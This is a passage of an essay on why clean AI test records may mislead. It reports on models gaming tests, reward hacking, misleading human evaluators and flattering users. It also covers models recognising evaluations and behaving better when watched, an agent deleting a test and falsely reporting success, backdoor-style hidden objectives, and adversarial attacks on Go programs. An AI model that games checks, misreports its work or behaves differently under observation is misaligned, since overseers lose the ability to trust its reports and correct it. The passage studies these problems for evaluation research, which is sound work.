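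Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each and measured how likely four Claude models from 2024 were to give a specific harmful answer. They then used small samples of requests to forecast the worst result in larger ones. With 900 requests, their forecasts for 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of their forecasts were that close.

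A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Still, such a forecast is much more informative than a record showing only that no failure occurred. A forecast that is too low can make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

The method can also reveal a danger that isn't apparent from any single request. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who tries them all has an 86% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A developer looking for requests that reliably produce harmful answers would find none.

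Jones and colleagues assumed that the test questions came from the same source as those in real use. They did not study cases where users ask about new things or attackers change their methods in response to the model. They also chose the behaviour in advance and, for most of the forecasts, had exact wording to look for. Their largest simulated deployment was about 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas a popular model may receive billions of questions a day. They expect the forecasts to extend that far, but checking this would have cost too much.

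The approach suits failures that become gradually more likely from one question to the next. The dosing error almost never happens when only one condition is present, but it happens every time when both are. The ten highest probabilities in the hospital's test would all be close to zero, and a curve fitted to them would not predict the jump.

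## Whether human testers miss systematic failures in real systems

The statistics of testing show how much testers could miss when they find no failures, but not how much they do miss in real systems. Researchers have found failures that people missed because nobody had tried the input, and others that people missed because they accepted a wrong output. The clearest case of an untried input comes from the board game Go.

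### A losing pattern in Go

KataGo, a free program published in 2019, plays the board game Go far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it uses a neural network to look ahead before each move. Enthusiasts and professionals have used it for years as an opponent and to analyse their own games, so many skilled people had a chance to see it blunder.

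Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses by training a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo:

1. The adversary started with an untrained network and played game after game against a fixed copy of KataGo.
2. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but had no access to the numbers inside the network.
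3. It faced early, weak versions of KataGo first and stronger ones once it was winning often enough.
4. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary the same way. It placed a small group of stones, let KataGo surround them with a ring, and then surrounded and captured the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

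This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to play well above the level of the best humans. Letting KataGo search more helped it only partly. When it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary lost to human amateurs.

A strong Go player on the research team studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help. The player won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The player even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy. Other players have since used it to beat several leading Go programs.

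As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in the three years since KataGo's publication. This is probably because such rings seldom arise in normal play, which gave KataGo few examples to learn from and its users few chances to see it fail. The hospital's test questions had the same kind of gap in coverage.

KataGo's weakness stayed hidden only because nobody reached it, since a lost game is easy to recognize. The weakness also did almost no harm until somebody deliberately exploited it. KataGo is therefore evidence that a very capable system can fail badly outside normal use, which matters a great deal if people attack the system. It is weaker evidence about a model used in a hospital, where patients are not trying to make the model fail.

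### Defences that stopped one attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, a new version using only a little search beat the original adversary in all 50 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version using much more search.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. Each one stopped the original attack almost completely, but none withstood an adversary that had trained against it:

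| Defence | Games won by the original adversary | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| More training on ring positions | None | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained in turn | Very few | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

The figures in the last column are for a defender that examined about 65,000 positions per move. Most of the new attacks still used rings, with different shapes or different stones inside them. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one ring often failed against the next. Another adversary used an unrelated trick that made KataGo needlessly give away two stones, and it won 91% of games at a setting with less search.

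The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds of training, a fresh adversary won 81% of games against a defender that examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% against one that examined 4,096. A hybrid network described in *ResTNet* (2024) also greatly reduced the original attack's success rate, which had averaged about 70%. KataGo's training website lists stronger networks released up to April 2026, so the current program may be less vulnerable than the versions tested.

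The repairs removed the known attack but left similar ones possible, as Wentworth would predict. They also made new attacks harder to find, which fits Ngo's view that a repair's success is a matter of degree. The third defence showed that Go programs with quite different networks shared the weakness, so their agreement about a ring position would have been no evidence that they were right. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is learning by self-play, which all the programs had in common.

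### Wrong answers that people approve

A language model's failures can be harder to recognise than a lost game. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes them even harder to recognise. The researchers used two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Each question had a known answer and each program had thorough tests, so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

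They recruited 35 experienced readers and ten students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and the programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They judged answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written each one. After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the share of correct answers hardly rose. People also accepted more of the wrong ones:

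| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, with rewards based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, with rewards based on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, with rewards for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators worked at least as hard as before. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the programmers wrote. The passage model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and its invented evidence became more convincing.

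Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the experiment has serious faults. On the passage task, the program that assigned rewards never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. The language model received passages cut so short that in about 86–88% of examples the remaining text did not contain the answer. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, so it learns to persuade instead. When Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

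The passage results are therefore poor evidence about how commercial training works. The programming results show, more narrowly, that a model rewarded for passing easy checks can get better at passing them without getting better at the task. Wen and colleagues chose that reward because it resembled what their evaluators did. The reward matched human verdicts nearly as well as two people's verdicts matched each other.

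A larger study from the same year did not depend on this training set-up. Writing in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared older and newer models from three families on problems such as addition, anagrams and questions about geography and science. The newer models declined fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers. Volunteers who checked the answers mistook wrong ones for right ones roughly 10% to 40% of the time, on some easy questions as well as hard ones. Those models are now several generations old, so their error rates are out of date, but the volunteers' difficulty in recognising errors may have changed less.

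### Checking with an AI system's help

Since then, researchers have tried giving human checkers an AI assistant. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues reported the largest test of this idea on safety-related tasks. They collected 3,957 questions with reliable answers, on tasks such as spotting deceptive replies, unsafe plans and factual errors. They paid 416 raters to judge these with or without AI help, and counted the most common answer among three raters as the committee's verdict.

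Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of questions and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. But the committees were right on only 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Both were wrong on about 22% of all questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. So people missed most of the model's errors even without an assistant's influence, partly because they found the same questions hard.

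Other raters had one of two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order, and the rater chose one. In the second, Google's model Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the others to the rater. Shi and colleagues compared each kind of help with the model that provided it:

| Help | Committees right when the model was wrong, unaided | With help | Change when the model was right |
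|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Of the roughly 1,370 questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees answered about 500 correctly and committees with Sonnet's help about 280. Overall accuracy, which was 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's, hardly showed the difference. Raters with help missed some errors they would have corrected alone, but they also correctly answered other questions they would have got wrong. A developer who measured only overall accuracy might conclude that the assistant was harmless or useful.

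Shi and colleagues say that the comparison is not causal. They collected the ratings in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people to the studies at random, so the raters with help may have differed from those without it. The assistants also worked without web search on two sets of factual questions, although the models had used search when they answered those questions on their own. Poor advice on those questions may therefore explain some of the decline. The researchers also chose tasks on which a model scored below 70%, so the results do not show how often people miss errors in easier work.

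The decline is still plausible, because it appeared with both kinds of help and the raters' choices also support it. In a set of questions about deceptive replies, when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another on its list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time. They could not see the ranking, so they were not simply deferring to it, and the wrong answer apparently looked best to them too.

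### Errors of omission

How easily people notice an error also depends on its type. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with moral judgements about situations shown in a picture and a short text. An AI model wrote step-by-step reasoning for each judgement. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and put one error into the rest, such as a missing necessary step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Each of 800 participants read one example and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

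| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Participants noticed a missing step much less often than the other errors. Only 39.4% reported an error when a step was missing, and some of them were probably guessing, since 15.5% reported an error where there was none. An omission is harder to notice than a contradiction or an invented detail because the reader has to know what should have been there. Participants who missed an error of any kind trusted the model about as much as those who had read sound reasoning. Confident wording also made participants less likely to report an error (40.5%, compared with 50.4% when the reasoning sounded hesitant).

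The dosing model's mistake is an omission. Its explanation might correctly state that failing kidneys clear the drug slowly and that the dose should therefore be 50 mg, but fail to mention the antifungal.

AI checkers had the same weakness. Six models detected 30–68% of the missing steps, compared with 70–94% of the contradictions. Telling a checker to look specifically for missing steps raised its detection rate to 90%, but it also reported errors in half of the sound examples. Omissions were also the most common fault that Park and colleagues found in model-written reasoning with no planted errors.

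Moral questions have no agreed answers, and some participants may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state. A pharmacist would have a clearer standard for what an explanation should include. On the other hand, participants learned from the question that there might be an error, a warning that ordinary users do not get.

### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI's release of a sycophantic GPT-4o in April 2025 shows that a failure can get past a large developer's tests. OpenAI says the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

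The update did well in the automated evaluations and the trial with users, and only some expert testers had misgivings. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the hands-on testers had not explicitly reported it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than a few testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising bad ideas, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

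The model did well on one of the tests partly because of its flaw. People tend to like flattery, so a trial that measures whether they like a model can give a sycophantic one a higher score. A larger trial of the same kind would have given the same misleading result more precisely. The testers who felt uneasy were closer to the truth, but they had only an impression to weigh against a measurement. The episode resembles Challenger more than SIKE because somebody had noticed a sign of the problem before the release.

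### How researchers counted the failures users did not report

Large numbers of users exposed the flattery within days, but they may leave most individual failures unreported. Potts and Sudhof found no sign of a problem from the user in 79% of the conversations they counted as failures. How much this figure means depends on how they identified a failure, since 100,000 conversations had no answer key. They used AI models in two stages:

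1. Three models labelled each conversation with signals from a list of 63, such as a factual error by the chatbot or a correction by the user.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 received a summary of these labels, without the conversation itself, and decided whether the chatbot had failed and whether the user had reacted.

Potts and Sudhof chose this method because it made different models agree more often. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict 94% of the time when they worked from the summaries, and 86% when they read the conversations directly. But because both models used the same summaries, a mistake in a summary could lead them to agree on a wrong verdict. Agreement was also weaker on some of the underlying signals, including whether the chatbot had made a factual error.

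The count of 62,557 failures is therefore a rough estimate, and it includes replies that were accurate but missed what the user wanted. It also doesn't show how many of the failures were systematic. Potts and Sudhof sorted them by how the conversation went wrong, for example whether the user accepted a confident error or left. To find a hidden failure like the dosing error, they would have had to sort the failures by the kind of input that caused them.

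The study suggests which failures developers fix first. When newer models answered 2,000 of the users' messages, the share of answers with a failure fell from 41.7% to under 10%. With one of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers that drifted off topic fell from 74 to none, and answers that stalled the conversation fell from 167 to eight. Answers that rested on an unstated assumption fell only from 316 to 199. Users can easily see the first two problems, but an unstated assumption is an omission, which is harder to notice. This pattern is what we would expect from Wentworth's argument about repairs, although off-topic answers may simply be easier to fix.

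### Failures that people found quickly

People have found many other failures quickly. In March 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. In May 2024 Google's AI search summaries included advice to put glue on pizza, which users were sharing within two weeks of the feature's general release in the United States. Testers also catch many failures before release, few of which become news. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided committees correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans in one dataset.

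These failures were easy to trigger and easy to recognise, and the people who saw them had a reason to speak up. The same is true of software failures. In Potts and Sudhof's data, visible reactions to failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and often know enough to object. If a popular coding model had a systematic failure that made programs crash, users would probably notice it soon.

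Once people know about a failure, they can also test for it directly. KataGo's developer confirmed the ring weakness and soon had a version that beat the original adversary. After withdrawing GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to the evaluations required for release. Such tests protect against the same failure returning, but they may not cover its variants, as the later attacks on KataGo showed.

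### What the known cases can show

Somebody eventually detected every failure described here, since an undetected failure could not have been included. The list would look the same whether people eventually found every failure or only one in ten, so it cannot show that hidden failures are always found or that most never are.

The delay before discovery is more informative. If people find failures at a steady rate, then:

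failures waiting to be found ≈ failures found per year × average years before discovery

Suppose people find ten serious failures a year in some type of system, and each has existed for three years when it is found, as KataGo's had. Then at any time, these systems contain about 30 failures that people will find later. If discovery took three days, as with GPT-4o's flattery, the number would be about 0.08. Neither figure includes failures that nobody will ever find. Developers often replace language models, so a failure that would take three years to find may disappear with its model or pass unnoticed into the next one.

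Experiments avoid part of this problem because the researchers know the right answers in advance. They show that people can miss a large share of the errors they are shown. Unaided committees failed to give the right answer on 63% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, and Park and colleagues' participants missed 61% of the missing steps. But researchers can include only errors that someone can recognise, and audits of models with planted objectives have the same limit. These figures measure how often people overlook known errors under particular conditions, not how many unknown errors a model has.

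The KataGo case shows that a serious systematic failure can survive years of expert use, but nobody has counted such failures in current language models. The evidence suggests that hidden failures are most likely where the triggering input is rare, the mistake is an omission, and no later event reveals it. The dosing error meets all three conditions, but most errors in code that people run and test do not.

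## Whether models behave in use as they do in tests

Even testers who recognise every error they see can be wrong about how a model will behave in use. Users may ask things the test left out, or the model may respond differently because something marks the input as a test. The dosing test misled the hospital only because of what it left out, so better questions would have exposed the error, but they help much less if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test.

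### Cars that passed in the laboratory

Between 2008 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the standard emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to about 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's engineers intended to deceive regulators, but the software only followed a rule linking signs of a test to certain engine settings. A language model might acquire a similar rule without anyone writing it, if training rewarded good behaviour mainly on inputs that looked like tests.

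Researchers found the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. John German, who helped lead the work at the International Council on Clean Transportation, had expected American diesels to be fairly clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. Later tests found high emissions on the road from other makers' cars too. Some of these had no manipulated software, and their emissions were higher on the road because ordinary driving differed from the laboratory test. A gap between test and use therefore doesn't show that a system detected the test, but measuring the system in use can reveal the gap whatever its cause.

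### Three ways to measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a conversation and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes other early work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the precise purpose of an alignment test.

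Asking a model whether it is being tested may prompt it to consider a possibility it would otherwise have ignored. Researchers therefore also read the reasoning that many models write before answering, and count how often the models mention a test. This method misses anything that affects the answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

In a third method, researchers record the numbers inside the network while the model processes test prompts and real ones, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes scored above 0.7 on the same scale for all six models studied. But a probe might respond to the style of the prompts, and a model can contain information that has no effect on its answer.

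Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the first two methods on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of the model to classify conversations, and had another program search the original reasoning for statements about being in an alignment test:

| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
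|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% |
| A mathematics exam | 99.93% | None |

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, but its reasoning seldom mentioned being tested. Its classifications seemed to depend largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

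### Figures for newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) used all three methods. When asked, the model easily told fully simulated sessions from real ones, but it had more trouble with simulations that continued real coding sessions using working tools. A probe could also partly separate real coding sessions from the simulations derived from them. About 30% of the simulations scored no higher than the median real session, compared with the 50% expected if the probe could not tell them apart. Anthropic was concerned that the model recognised fully simulated sessions so easily, because the company relies on them to predict behaviour in many high-stakes situations.

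The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Opus 4.8 independently, found that the model could distinguish real data from synthetic versions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. In one set of sabotage tests, its reasoning included unprompted mentions of being tested 26.3% of the time. The institute advised caution in interpreting its results, partly because of this awareness.

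Anthropic also looked for signs that the model's internal activity concerned a grader, the person or system that would score its answer. It found them in around 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Anthropic does not yet trust this method to give precise rates, but the result suggests that reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to detect this.

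In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in the autumn, the company had an AI investigator examine the model's internal activity during simulated sessions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of these sessions contained signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema notes that the system card does not report whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

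The 43% can't be compared directly with an earlier figure for Claude Mythos Preview, because considering that it might be in a test is a weaker condition than acting on that possibility. Mythos Preview privately considered it in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The trend is clearer where researchers applied one method to several models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at recognizing tests. Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026).

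A test can become unusable if the model identifies it as a test. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic says it withheld the full results of one set of Claude Haiku 4.5 tests, whose scenarios involved extreme acts such as blackmail. The model's responses often included remarks that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real case.

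### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, but in some cases recognition has clearly changed what a model did. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that, during a test of finding obscure information on the web, the model sometimes worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answer key. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) likewise report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of a test has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

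Examples like these cannot show how large the effect usually is. To estimate it for Opus 4.8, Anthropic tried to suppress recognition and measured what happened:

1. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts that did and did not suggest testing or monitoring. This gave three patterns of activity associated with evaluation awareness.
2. They weakened each pattern while the model worked through 200 simulated scenarios.
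3. As a control, they weakened unrelated patterns, such as the difference between a sentence about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

Weakening any of the three patterns made the model mention tests less and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, including deception, help with misuse and leaving out important information. Behaviours that had been almost absent, such as seeking power, stayed rare. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes a similar result for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5.

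Some of the increase in Opus 4.8's misaligned behaviour may have come from damage to the model. The unrelated patterns also increased this behaviour, though by less, and all the interventions made the model's output worse. The model's reasoning often identified a problem that its answer ignored, which could be a result of damage or how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Anthropic tentatively concludes that evaluation awareness may modestly increase honesty and thoroughness.

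Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models working as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it a purpose for the test changed its performance substantially, and the direction of the change depended on whether that purpose was correct.

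In a small experiment on a newer model, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the same sentence added, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added sentence also hinted at the test's purpose. It comes from a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

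Cheating can make a test score hard to interpret, whether or not the model cheats because it recognizes the test. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment instead of solving the task. Its measured ability therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and scored those attempts.

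An invented example shows how much a strong effect could matter. Suppose a model never misbehaves in conversations it classifies as tests, but misbehaves in 1% of the rest. It recognizes 99% of tests and also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. In 1,000 tests, it would fail to recognize only about ten, so testers would have about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. If they saw none, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.3%. In a million real conversations, the model would misbehave about 9,500 times, a rate of 0.95%.

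None of these experiments shows a current model with such a sharp switch. Whether a model recognises a test also matters less for mistakes than for misconduct, since the dosing error would occur either way. Evaluation awareness is therefore a strong reason to doubt a clean test record on honesty or obedience, but less reason to doubt one on drug doses.

### Tests built from real conversations

Developers have responded by making tests more like real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI describe a method they call deployment simulation:

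1. Take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use other AI models to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and count the known kinds.
4. Use the counts to forecast how often each kind will occur, and check the forecasts after release.

Simulated conversations deal with both causes of the gap between how models behave in tests and in use, because the inputs come from users and contain few signs of a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, and 5.38% of real ones.

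When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed at least 1.5-fold between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for a test made of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. The simulation's worst forecast was for a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

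The sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' software. A hospital would probably use a dosing model in one of these ways. Past conversations also can't cover uses that nobody has invented yet. A random sample can easily miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Even if the hospital's replayed questions included a patient with both conditions, the AI model judging the answers would still have to mark 50 mg as wrong.

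OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't obtain such evidence, because users' conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That makes WildChat useful for an independent check, but a hospital that wants better forecasts still has to rely on the developer.

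### Monitoring after release

Monitoring real use removes the need to imitate it, as the road tests did for diesel cars. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of the sessions. In one, an agent deleted a test that it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the set.

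Developers can use what they find to improve later tests. OpenAI suspended internal use of a model designed for long tasks after incidents occurred, and built new tests from the failures it had observed. Models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. In 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after disclosing incidents in cybersecurity tests that had increased its uncertainty.

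The Institute for Security and Technology argues that oversight should rely less on tests before release and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Gradual release limits how many people a failure can reach. Monitoring usually detects a failure only after it has happened, and it needs some sign that something went wrong. Transluce could compare an agent's report with the files it had changed, but a record of the dosing model's answers would contain nothing to check them against.

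## What would make trust after testing warranted

When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on tests that somebody built. The claim is only as sound as those tests, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). People can agree on this whatever they think of clean records. If a long record earns trust, it is because the tests could have exposed a failure. If hidden failures are likely, the hospital needs to know what its tests would miss. And even if most doctors never read a test report, somebody has to decide whether the pharmacists should go on checking doses. Trust should therefore depend on the power of the search, meaning the chance that it would have found a failure if there was one. Testers can measure or increase that power in several ways.

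### Planting errors to see who finds them

Testers can measure how much a search misses by planting flaws for it to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers, including two commercial services and versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The models caught the first set of errors too easily, so Litvak made the next set harder by deleting text as well as altering it. For example, Litvak deleted the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

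The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the improvement came from using different systems.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, along with details of what the researchers had registered in advance. A careful reviewer would have asked whether the researchers had measured anything else.

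In Litvak's ranking, all 11 systems missed the same seven errors out of 100, which is a measure of their shared blind spot. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500. Part of the difference arises because several systems were versions of the same model, and part because some errors were harder than others. Whatever the causes, a hospital can use the 7% as a rough estimate of the share of errors that would get past any number of similar checkers. With only 100 errors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

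The systems together missed a larger share of the omissions than of all the errors. If 35 of the 100 errors were omissions, for instance, the systems together missed a fifth of those and none of the other errors.

Litvak also considers using planted errors to estimate how many real ones exist. If reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors of some type, each real error of that type that they find would count as ten. But if a type of error is in the reviewers' blind spot, they will catch none of the planted errors and probably none of the real ones, so the estimate becomes zero divided by zero.

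A high catch rate can also mislead if a reviewer objects to nearly everything. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the planted errors but made 512 comments, and Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were wrong. Some may have identified real faults in the original papers. Litvak used an AI model to match comments with planted errors and checked only some of the matches by hand. Nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble the ones psychologists make.

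*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this last problem with long solutions to difficult questions in medicine, mathematics and other fields. Models produced many of the flawed solutions, and experts marked where each one went wrong. Researchers can then tell whether a checker found the actual flaw or rejected a wrong answer for a bad reason. A checker that relies on bad reasons may also reject correct answers.

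The hospital could put wrong doses in the pharmacists' queue and remove them before they reached a patient. If one of those doses was 50 mg for a patient with both conditions, the test would show whether the pharmacists had learned the wrong rule. But the person planting it would have to know that the right dose was 25 mg. Someone with the same training as the pharmacists would plant other errors, and the pharmacists might catch every one even if they had learned the wrong rule.

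### Searching a model for a planted objective

Developers can also plant a flaw in the model itself. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit faults in the programs that score models' answers during training. For example, the model had learned from invented documents that such programs favoured recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams who did not know the model's objective then tried to find it. Three had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

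Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed had only the model's replies. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill. The other teams also had an advantage that testers of an ordinary model would lack, because the training data contained documents describing the faults that the model exploited. There is no such document to find if the dosing model makes its error because its training included hardly any patients with both conditions.

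People cannot repeat an exercise of this kind once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and the single model with 56:

1. They trained copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. Half the copies learned from example conversations and half from documents describing the behaviour.
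2. They trained every copy not to admit to its behaviour, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest.
3. The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each copy, sometimes with the help of an extra tool, and made ten guesses about what the behaviour was.
4. Another model compared the guesses with the true behaviour and counted a success if any of them matched.

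The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts by conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second model to write many different openings for the copy to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. On copies that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, this tool succeeded 86.6% of the time. On copies that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested the tool only on the easier copies would greatly overestimate what it could find in a new model.

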